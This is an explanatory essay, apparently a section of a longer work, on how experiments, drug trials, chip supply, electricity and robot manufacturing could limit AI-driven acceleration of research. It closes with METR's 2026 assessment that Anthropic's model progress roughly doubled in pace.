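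AlphaFold also replaced only one kind of experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that laboratory methods show in more detail the small molecules attached to a protein, which matter for designing drugs. And researchers can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking that protein will help a patient.

### Amodei's estimate for biology

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), tried to estimate how much AI could speed up biology as a whole. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He suggests asking how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, just as an air force might ask whether it is short of pilots or planes. He lists five things that could limit the benefit:

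- The outside world has its own pace. Cells and animals take time to grow and react, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- The necessary data may not exist. Like Kelly, Amodei gives the example of physicists who need a collider.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

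Amodei expects these limits to hold AI systems back most at first. Over time, the systems could find ways around many of them, for example by developing a test on cells to replace one on live animals.

Amodei guesses that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He thinks more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His evidence is that the same few people make them repeatedly, often on small budgets, and often years after they first became possible. For example, he says biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, a method of editing genes, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it as a tool.

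The discovery of CRISPR depended on both data analysis and laboratory work. In 1987, biologists noticed strange repeated stretches of DNA in a bacterium but didn't know what they were for. In 2005, three groups searching databases found that the pieces between the repeats matched viral DNA. A 2007 experiment showed that these pieces protect bacteria from infection, and a gene-editing tool based on CRISPR followed in 2012. A better reasoner might have spotted the match earlier, but only after other laboratories had sequenced the right viruses.

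Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one. Both could mean progress a hundred times faster, but one year leaves much less time for experiments that depend on each other. Suppose each discovery takes six rounds of experiments, one after another, and each round takes two months. A thousand teams working in parallel could make a thousand discoveries in a year, but no discovery would take less than a year, and two discoveries would take two years if the second built on the first.

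### Automated laboratories

Amodei assumes that AI systems would run experiments themselves, by controlling robots or instructing people. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, tested part of this ability in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). Its staff built a system called Albert, in which copies of a language model propose theories, choose and run an experiment, and revise the theories. They placed Albert in five virtual worlds with invented laws of nature, so it couldn't succeed by remembering real science. Each world had around five rules to discover and three to six simulated instruments, and Albert had up to 24 hours.

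Scores rose sharply with models released over the previous six months. Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world with GPT-5.5, but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. With either model, it found at most three of the five rules in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds. These scores are somewhat generous, because ARIA counted the best of three attempts and didn't penalise false rules.

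In a second test, Albert had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material, and each experiment had a cost. ARIA also tried letting Albert write its own programs or remember strategies from earlier attempts, but surprisingly, neither automatically helped much.

The results suggest that AI systems are getting better at choosing experiments and learning from them. They don't show how much faster a real laboratory would become, since the simulated instruments involved no chemicals or living cells. Robots can work all night and handle many samples at once, but they can't make cells divide sooner. If a type of human cell divides once a day, an experiment that needs ten divisions takes ten days. Choosing better experiments would help mainly by reducing the number of rounds of experiments needed.

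### A drug trial, stage by stage

Medicine has some of the slowest experiments, because researchers have to see what a drug does in people. The next table follows a typical new drug.

| Stage | What better reasoning could shorten | What depends on the body |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in cells and animals, often several years | Finding a good molecule and rejecting toxic ones | How fast cells and animals react |
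| Phase 1: dozens of volunteers, several months | Choosing doses and analysing results | How soon side effects appear at each dose |
| Phase 2: up to several hundred patients, months to two years | Choosing patients who are likely to benefit | How soon the disease improves or gets worse |
| Phase 3: hundreds or thousands of patients, one to four years | Recruiting, if a better drug needs fewer patients | The course of the disease, and slow side effects |
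| Review by a regulator, often six months to a year | Preparing and checking the evidence | Nothing |

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Statistics support this claim, since weaker drugs need larger trials. To detect a drug's effect reliably, a trial needs roughly 16/*d*² patients in each of two groups, where *d* is the size of the effect divided by the normal variation between patients (the standard deviation). A weak drug with a *d* of 0.2 needs 800 patients in total, while a strong one with a *d* of 0.8 needs 50.

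If clinics recruit 20 patients a month, recruiting enough patients for a trial takes 40 months for the weak drug and two and a half for the strong one. If the disease also progresses so slowly that each patient needs 18 months of treatment, the trials take 58 months and 20.5 months. The strong drug works four times as well, but its trial is less than three times as fast because 18 of its 20.5 months are needed for treatment.

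Researchers could avoid some of this wait if an early sign, such as a blood test, predicted how the disease would develop, but they would first have to confirm the prediction in patients, which also takes time. Safety also limits how small a trial can be. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in a thousand, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works.

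The Covid vaccines show how fast trials can go. Amodei says that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months and arguably should have done so in about two. Some of the delay was administrative. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the results of its final trial. But two months would have been very tight. Volunteers for the Moderna vaccine received two doses four weeks apart, and its main trial counted infections only from two weeks after the second dose, so even the first volunteer's results could not count until six weeks after the first dose.

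Amodei assumes that each drug takes about a year from start to finish, with many drugs developed in parallel and a few attempts at each. This fits within 5 to 10 years, so his forecast doesn't depend on trials as short as two months. He recognises that drugs against ageing are harder to test, because ageing takes decades.

### What a hundredfold rise in thinking would yield

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the physical side of research into a growth model for technology as a whole. Let *A* be the level of technology, *C* the amount of cognitive labour in research, and *P* the amount of physical labour and equipment. Leaving out a constant, the growth rate of technology is

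(*C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3)^0.75 × *A*^(−2.4).

The 0.7 is cognitive labour's share of research, which MacAskill and Moorhouse base on US data in which pay makes up about 70% of research spending. The rest is the growth equation that modellers use for AI, with *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 2.4.

If cognitive labour rises a hundredfold while physical inputs stay fixed, research effort rises by a factor of 100^0.7, or about 25. Progress is at first 25^0.75, or about 11, times faster. If the formula left out physical inputs, progress would be 32 times faster.

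The gain then shrinks because ideas get harder to find. Technology normally improves by about 1.25% a year in this model. After the hundredfold rise, the first year brings nearly ten years of normal progress, and the first ten years bring about 49 years' worth. By then, progress is only 2.6 times faster than normal.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a much larger rise than a hundredfold. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for ten years after AI systems match human researchers, a total rise of about ten million times. They think a 10,000-fold rise would be enough for a century of progress in a decade, even allowing for physical limits. One reason is that AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the best experiments and analysing the results. Another is that large advances in mathematics and computer science could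 raise the average rate of progress across fields even if medicine stood still.

Much depends on the formula's assumption that the elasticity of substitution is 1, which means that more thinking can always make up for a lack of equipment. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, a hundredfold rise in thinking would initially make progress only 2.4 times faster, and a ten-million-fold rise would make it barely faster than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a version in which research depends increasingly on experiments that must happen one after another. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear.

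### Research done on computers

AI research avoids many of these delays. Researchers can copy a neural network exactly, change one thing, repeat the experiment and read every number inside the network, whereas biologists often get only noisy, partial measurements of a cell. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect abundant AI labour to speed up computer science much more than drug development or particle physics.

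AI researchers can't calculate exactly what a training run will produce, so they have to run tests. The more a test costs, the more they should think before running it. *If Anyone Builds It* compares software engineers, who constantly try things out because it is cheap, with the builders of space probes, who plan for a long time and fit as many experiments as they can into each probe. Small AI experiments are like ordinary software, while the largest training runs are more like space probes.

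AI research also needs more equipment per researcher than most science does. If labour's share of AI research is about a third, instead of the 0.7 in MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, a hundredfold rise in cognitive labour multiplies research effort by only 4.6 instead of 25. An AI company doesn't have to wait for cells to grow, but it may depend more heavily on its supply of chips, and improving chips still takes physical experiments.

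## Chips, factories and electricity

AI companies have never had to work with a fixed stock of chips for long, because supply has kept growing quickly. Further growth depends on new factories, buildings and power plants, most of which take years to complete. AI systems could shorten some of these delays, and with good enough robots they might eventually build the factories themselves.

### From a design to a working data centre

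A few companies, including Nvidia, Google and Amazon, design AI chips. They pay the Taiwanese company TSMC to make nearly all of them, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. TSMC prints circuits onto discs of silicon, called wafers, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called packaging. The finished chips go into servers in data centres, which need enough electricity and cooling to run them.

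AI systems could probably speed up chip design most easily, because designers mostly think and run simulations. Forethought notes that a new design can often go into production without delay. A better lithography machine takes much longer to have any effect, since ASML has to build it and chip makers have to install it. Production is also slow because each wafer has to go through hundreds of steps in order, which typically takes around three months.

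The more computing power a company wants, the longer it has to wait. The next table combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* with the main reasons for each delay.

| What the company needs | Typical wait | Physical reasons | Commercial and legal reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips, up to about $30 million of computing | Almost none | None | Finding a provider with free chips |
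| Tens of thousands of its own chips | 6 months | Production and delivery | Negotiations, and competition from other buyers |
| A new data centre | 1–2 years | Construction | Finance and permits |
| A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years | Construction | Finance and permits |
| More equipment in existing chip factories | 2 years | Installing the machines and getting them to work reliably | A wait of 12–18 months for ASML to deliver |
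| A new chip factory | 4–5 years | About 3 years of construction | Permits, and finding buyers for the chips |

Many of these waits are longer than they physically have to be. Elon Musk's company xAI completed its Colossus data centre, which had over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, saving time by using an existing factory building. Legal delays can last longer than construction. US federal environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, although Epoch AI expects them to be less of an obstacle in the current political climate.

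Investors also slow expansion, because a thousandfold increase would cost at least a thousand times as much and nobody knows whether it would be profitable. Epoch AI therefore expects them to fund it in stages, checking the returns on each stage before paying for the next. Larger projects take longer to produce returns, and Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the wait. If OpenAI kept growing at its 2025 rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2030, but the longer waits would delay that until about 2035.

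This part of the delay might shrink if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, because investors would have less reason to doubt the returns. They could then order several stages at once, but they would still have to wait for the factories.

### Growth and shortages

Computing capacity has so far grown very fast despite these delays. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. By January 2026 it exceeded that of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, a model released in 2022, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

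Newer figures from Epoch AI suggest slower growth. The capacity that chip companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at this rate, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate, so a doubling time of nine months is a better guide to the near future than seven. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

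A leading company can increase its computing power faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that also counts memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to do calculations grew 2.6-fold. If this continues, AI companies will be able to run many more artificial researchers, but the computing available for each researcher's experiments will grow more slowly or fall.

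The component in shortest supply has shifted from packaging to memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a shortage of packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four largest US designers of AI chips used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. That shortage eased as TSMC expanded, but by the second half of 2025 the same four companies were using nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

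Advanced wafers may be next. The four companies used only about 11% of them in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and other computers. But even buying every advanced wafer would increase their supply only about ninefold, and any further increase would require more factories.

These shortages resemble the economists' weak links, since solving one problem soon exposes another. But a shortage can be temporary. TSMC relieved the packaging shortage within about a year, much less time than it would have taken to build a new chip factory.

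The evidence of a power shortage is less direct. A single AI chip uses around 1,000 watts, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres could draw tens of gigawatts, roughly as much as New York State at its peak. Epoch AI warns that chips will sit in warehouses if the grid can't power them, and eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* lists power and cooling among the possible causes of delay for companies building their own clusters. Neither gives the number of chips idle for lack of power. Large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, so a serious shortage could last longer than the packaging shortage did.

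Money could also run short. As of June 2026, investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. To keep increasing their spending, they would have to use savings, borrow or find new investors.

### What slower growth would do to capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would matter, using METR's time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's compute also grew at a fairly steady rate.

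In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves only through experiments. If training compute and experiment compute both grow at a rate *g*, efficiency eventually grows at *r* × *g*, where *r* is the returns to research. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

*γ* × (1 + *r*) × *g*,

where *γ* (gamma) is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute, adjusted for efficiency, rises by 1%. Because both trends have been steady, Whitfill and colleagues infer that *γ* is constant. If so, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which would then double every 14 months instead of every seven.

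Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. In both families, the time horizon rose by a similar percentage for each 1% increase in compute, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. It levelled off somewhat for the largest models, partly because the developers had not increased the training data along with model size. They consider the results consistent with their theory but not decisive.

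They then used press reports of OpenAI's spending plans, which implied that its compute would keep growing at about the usual rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. With this slowdown, AI systems would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2033, instead of by 2029 on the old trend. Completing such tasks 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

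The forecast shows what would follow if compute were the main limit, but it isn't evidence that it is. Whitfill and colleagues leave thinking out of their equation for algorithmic progress, which, as they acknowledge, rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. An appendix adds human labour to the model with an elasticity of substitution of 1.

That version also gives the extra research labour needed to prevent a delay. Suppose *r* is 1, labour has a one-third weight in research, and labour and compute have both been growing threefold a year. If the growth rate of compute then halves, the time horizon grows 42% more slowly. Research labour would have to grow about 47-fold a year to cancel this out. A company that had just automated its research might manage that for a while, but no company could do it by hiring people.

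### Three feedback loops

AI systems could also speed up the supply of chips. Forethought describes two hardware feedback loops in addition to the software one. In one, AI systems do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which leads to better chips. In the other, AI systems and robots make more chips and do all the work this requires, from mining the materials to building the factories. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how much room each loop has for improvement.

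| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | 50% | 13 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Changing the factories and making a stock of new chips: many months | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | 80% | 5 on Earth, and 9 more using all the Sun's energy |

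Forethought considers the slowest loop the most likely to accelerate. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as many in the same time. Any improvement in robot technology then makes growth accelerate, unless raw materials become much harder to get. Software progress may not accelerate in the same way, because twice as much research may not double efficiency. For chips, doubling all research inputs has historically led to roughly five doublings in computing per dollar. Forethought expects fewer doublings if only the amount of thinking doubles, but probably still more than one.

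Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three. It calls these estimates very rough, and they leave out regulation, war and other human causes of delay. The estimate for chip production also assumes that robots can do all the physical work, which they can't do now.

The loops could operate one after another or overlap. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a software intelligence explosion slows after software has improved by about three orders of magnitude, and progress accelerates again once AI systems have improved chips and factories. In a faster scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI systems find much faster ways to make chips and build factories. Hardware progress then starts to accelerate before software progress has noticeably slowed.

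### How weak loops can reinforce each other

Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate separately may accelerate together. Suppose doubling research effort raises algorithmic efficiency by only 0.6 doublings. The number of AI researchers a company can run on a fixed stock of chips then also grows by 0.6 doublings. Their work adds 0.36 doublings of efficiency, the next round adds about 0.22, and the process fades. Now suppose the same doubling of effort, applied to chips, raises chip performance by 0.5 doublings. That loop would also fade by itself. But efficiency and chip performance multiply each other, so together they raise the number of AI researchers by 1.1 doublings, and each round of improvement is larger than the last.

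*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* applies this reasoning to many research fields and to the economy that pays for them. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation of other fields lead to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads from task to task fast enough.

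Even so, such an explosion might develop slowly, because improving hardware takes longer than improving software. If a software cycle took three months but new chips took a year to arrive, the company in the example would get diminishing returns from software for most of the year. Progress would speed up again each time new chips arrived. It would continue to accelerate from year to year, but much more slowly than in a loop that needed only software.

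### How fast robots could multiply

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* examines the chip production loop as part of a larger process, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. It predicts that this process will start later and run more slowly than an intelligence explosion. Factories take longer to build than AI systems take to train, there is less data on physical work, and robots improve more slowly than algorithms or chips. A company can also run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to make millions of robots.

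Forethought divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI systems would direct human workers, perhaps through phones with cameras, and plan the work of whole factories. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold, partly because many office workers would switch to physical work. In the second stage, robots would replace the human workers. In the third, tiny machines would build things at the scale of atoms, though nobody has built such a system.

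The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if AI systems controlled today's physical technology.

Forethought first compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturers produced about half as much value as their buildings and machines were worth. At that rate, they could produce enough to replace them in about two years. Forethought thinks that factories running day and night under very capable AI control could do it in a year or less. However, robots that had to multiply without outside help would also need mines and power plants, which usually need more equipment per dollar of output than factories do. Including them would lengthen the estimated time.

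The other method uses the time a robot would take to pay for itself to estimate how quickly the number of robots could double. A humanoid robot costs perhaps $100,000. If it worked day and night and was twice as productive as an average worker, it could do about $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But to double the number of robots that quickly, companies would have to build new factories in weeks, which would be extremely expensive. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years. Companies would also no longer have to pay people to plan and manage the work, which lowers the estimate to about a year or less.

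Forethought suggests in its main text that the first doubling would take roughly a year, but concludes in an appendix that it would take a few years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in number about every two years at times of high demand, so either figure seems possible for robots that can do most physical work, though the robots Forethought has in mind would have to do all of it.

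Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. With no improvement in technology, the number of robots grows a thousandfold in ten doublings, which take ten years. If the growth rate doubles after every five doublings, the same increase takes 7.5 years. If it doubles after every three, the increase takes 5.4 years, and if it doubles after every one, about two.

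A set of machines can't double faster than it can build a complete copy of itself, including the machines that make other machines. Smaller machines could double faster because they have more surface for their weight and can take in material more quickly. Simpler ones could also multiply faster, but they might not be able to build anything complicated. Some bacteria, for example, double in hours but have no brains to direct complex work. Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time for robots.

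Living things show that rapid copying is possible, but a fruit fly gets most of the complicated molecules it needs ready-made from its food. A chip factory needs extremely pure silicon and thousands of other materials and parts, most of which have to go through several industrial processes first. Robots may find faster ways to make these, but the comparison with flies and rats gives little idea of how much faster.

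### The distance to physical limits

Rapid growth can continue only while there is room for improvement. Davidson and colleagues measure that room in effective compute (computing power times algorithmic efficiency).

Davidson and colleagues compare an AI system with a human brain to gauge how much more efficient software could become. They estimate that a person's brain does about 10^24 calculations while learning over a lifetime. If training an AI system as capable as the best human experts took 10^29 comparable calculations, the brain would be 100,000 times more efficient, which leaves software five orders of magnitude of room to improve. Brains probably aren't the best possible learners, since they evolved under biological constraints and people spend little of their lives studying. They guess that this adds another four to 12 orders of magnitude. The total is between nine and 17, and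 they take the midpoint of 13.

The top of this range is 100 million times the bottom. The calculation also assumes that the brain's calculations are comparable to a computer's and depends on how much training the first such AI system needs. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note and say they have less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions.

The estimate for chip technology has a firmer basis in physics. Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. If each calculation erases about ten bits, a chip can do at most 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule. Current chips do about 10^13, so they could become about three million times more efficient (six and a half orders of magnitude) before reaching this limit. But nobody knows how to make chips that come close to it. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the current kind of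 chip could become only about 200 times more efficient. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit.

Davidson and colleagues estimate the limit on chip production by asking how much energy AI chips could use. AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity at the time, and they think this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these increases give a factor of 300,000, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the energy the Sun emits would add another nine. These are estimates of available energy, not likely use, and reaching even the limit on Earth would require a vast amount of land, materials and construction.

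Stating the gains in orders of magnitude also makes them sound larger than their likely effect on what AI systems can do. Forethought estimates that, if capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have recently, software could produce roughly four more jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and chip technology roughly two.

Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so growing by 13 orders of magnitude would take 13 years at that rate. Chips have doubled in energy efficiency every two to three years. At that pace, they would need 15 to 23 years to become 200 times more efficient and 43 to 65 years to reach Landauer's limit.

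Forethought thinks progress could conceivably become 100 times faster, with effective compute doubling every day or so, partly because a company can sometimes make and test changes such as better prompts and scaffolds in a day. Such changes would run out long before software had improved by 13 orders of magnitude. The pace would then depend on how quickly a company could train new models, unless it had also found a way to make chips or factories in days.

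## What the measured pace of AI progress shows

AI companies now use a great deal of AI labour in their own research. Outsiders can therefore examine whether progress has sped up, and whether something other than AI could have caused any speedup, instead of relying entirely on growth models and comparisons with other industries.

### What would separate the two cases

If chips, data and training time limit progress, extra AI labour should make little difference until those inputs also grow faster. If thinking is the limit, extra AI labour should speed up progress even while compute grows at its usual rate. A company that has added a lot of AI labour might see any of four results.

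| Progress | Growth in compute | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up | Same as before | Added thinking still helps |
| Speeds up | Faster than before | Thinking, compute or both |
| Doesn't speed up, though the AI systems have good ideas | Same as before | Experiments, training runs or data are holding it back |
| Doesn't speed up, and the AI systems have poor ideas | Same as before | The AI systems lack an ability that research needs |

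The first result would show that physical limits aren't yet blocking the added labour, but not what would happen with a thousand times as much labour or with no new chips. If the pace merely doubled, that would rule out only the lowest values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute.

Doubling the pace of AI progress without faster growth in compute would require a large speedup in algorithmic research. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, so that effective compute grows ninefold, and a capability score rises by the same amount with each ninefold increase. For the score to rise twice as fast, effective compute has to grow 81-fold a year. If training compute still only triples, efficiency has to grow 27-fold. That is three triplings a year instead of one, so algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast.

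### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined test scores for unreleased models, along with records of training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and that METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

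METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It uses a method from educational testing that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so analysts can compare models evaluated on different tests. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divide the second slope by the first.

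METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR was confident that training compute didn't cause the change, because Anthropic's use of it was growing no faster than before.

This result surprised people who study the question. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute, so some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast to cause one. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

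METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, other causes would account for about 20% of the increase, so Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before even without the extra help from AI.

METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but none of them accounts for how long it has lasted. This argument works by elimination, so it depends on how well METR could measure the other causes. Most of the evidence behind the 80% figure is secret.

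Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and doesn't yet do much research independently. The acceleration is therefore better evidence of the value of a large team of assistants than of what would happen if AI systems replaced the researchers. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

### How much depends on the method

The confidence interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to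 the benchmarks, which would make the comparison misleading. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October. A few recent models can greatly change the slope of a line that covers only one year.

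Naam, who thinks the feedback loop is still several times too weak to sustain itself, offers another explanation in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. An advance is usually easier to make once a competitor has shown it is possible. METR also recognises that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But catching up can't explain progress beyond what competitors have achieved, and the unreleased models may be well beyond that.

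Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. Their finding is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a research budget also pays for staff, data, experiments and the chips that run AI agents. Experiment compute matters most here, because if Anthropic had also run far more experiments than its earlier growth would suggest, the acceleration would fit the second row of the table as well as the first.

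The index may also be a poor guide to useful ability, because it covers easily checked tasks, which companies find easiest to train for. METR therefore can't say whether work with less clearly defined goals has improved as quickly. But the index can also miss improvements. In August, Anthropic reported that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on the index, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates to about a month of progress. The improvement was much larger on a test of how well the model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

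### The missing bottleneck, and the missing evidence

METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data. These are most of the physical limits in dispute, and METR had much better information about them than outsiders normally get.

METR has low confidence in this finding, however. Its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it may have missed an important one. Finding nothing that would stop progress also doesn't imply that progress will keep accelerating, because a company can keep improving its models without improving them faster and faster. METR does think there is a significant risk of further acceleration, because it saw no strong diminishing returns either.

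Readers can't properly check any of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, from the public version. Anthropic had the right to remove private information, and said it wanted to avoid releasing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR accepts that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Even readers who saw everything might disagree, since METR's own staff did, and much of the secret evidence had several plausible interpretations.

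Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

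Earlier, in August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but most readers would not have guessed how close the figure was to two.

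A doubling also matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, whereas the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

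Other companies could make such comparisons easier by publishing their own records. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI released a history of how well its models predict text after pretraining, and proposed using this to track the pace of progress. Prediction error is harder to lower by training for a particular benchmark. But it also falls when a company uses more compute, so outsiders would need compute figures to work out how much the research had contributed.

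### Why a twelvefold gain for staff is weak evidence

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index shows. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

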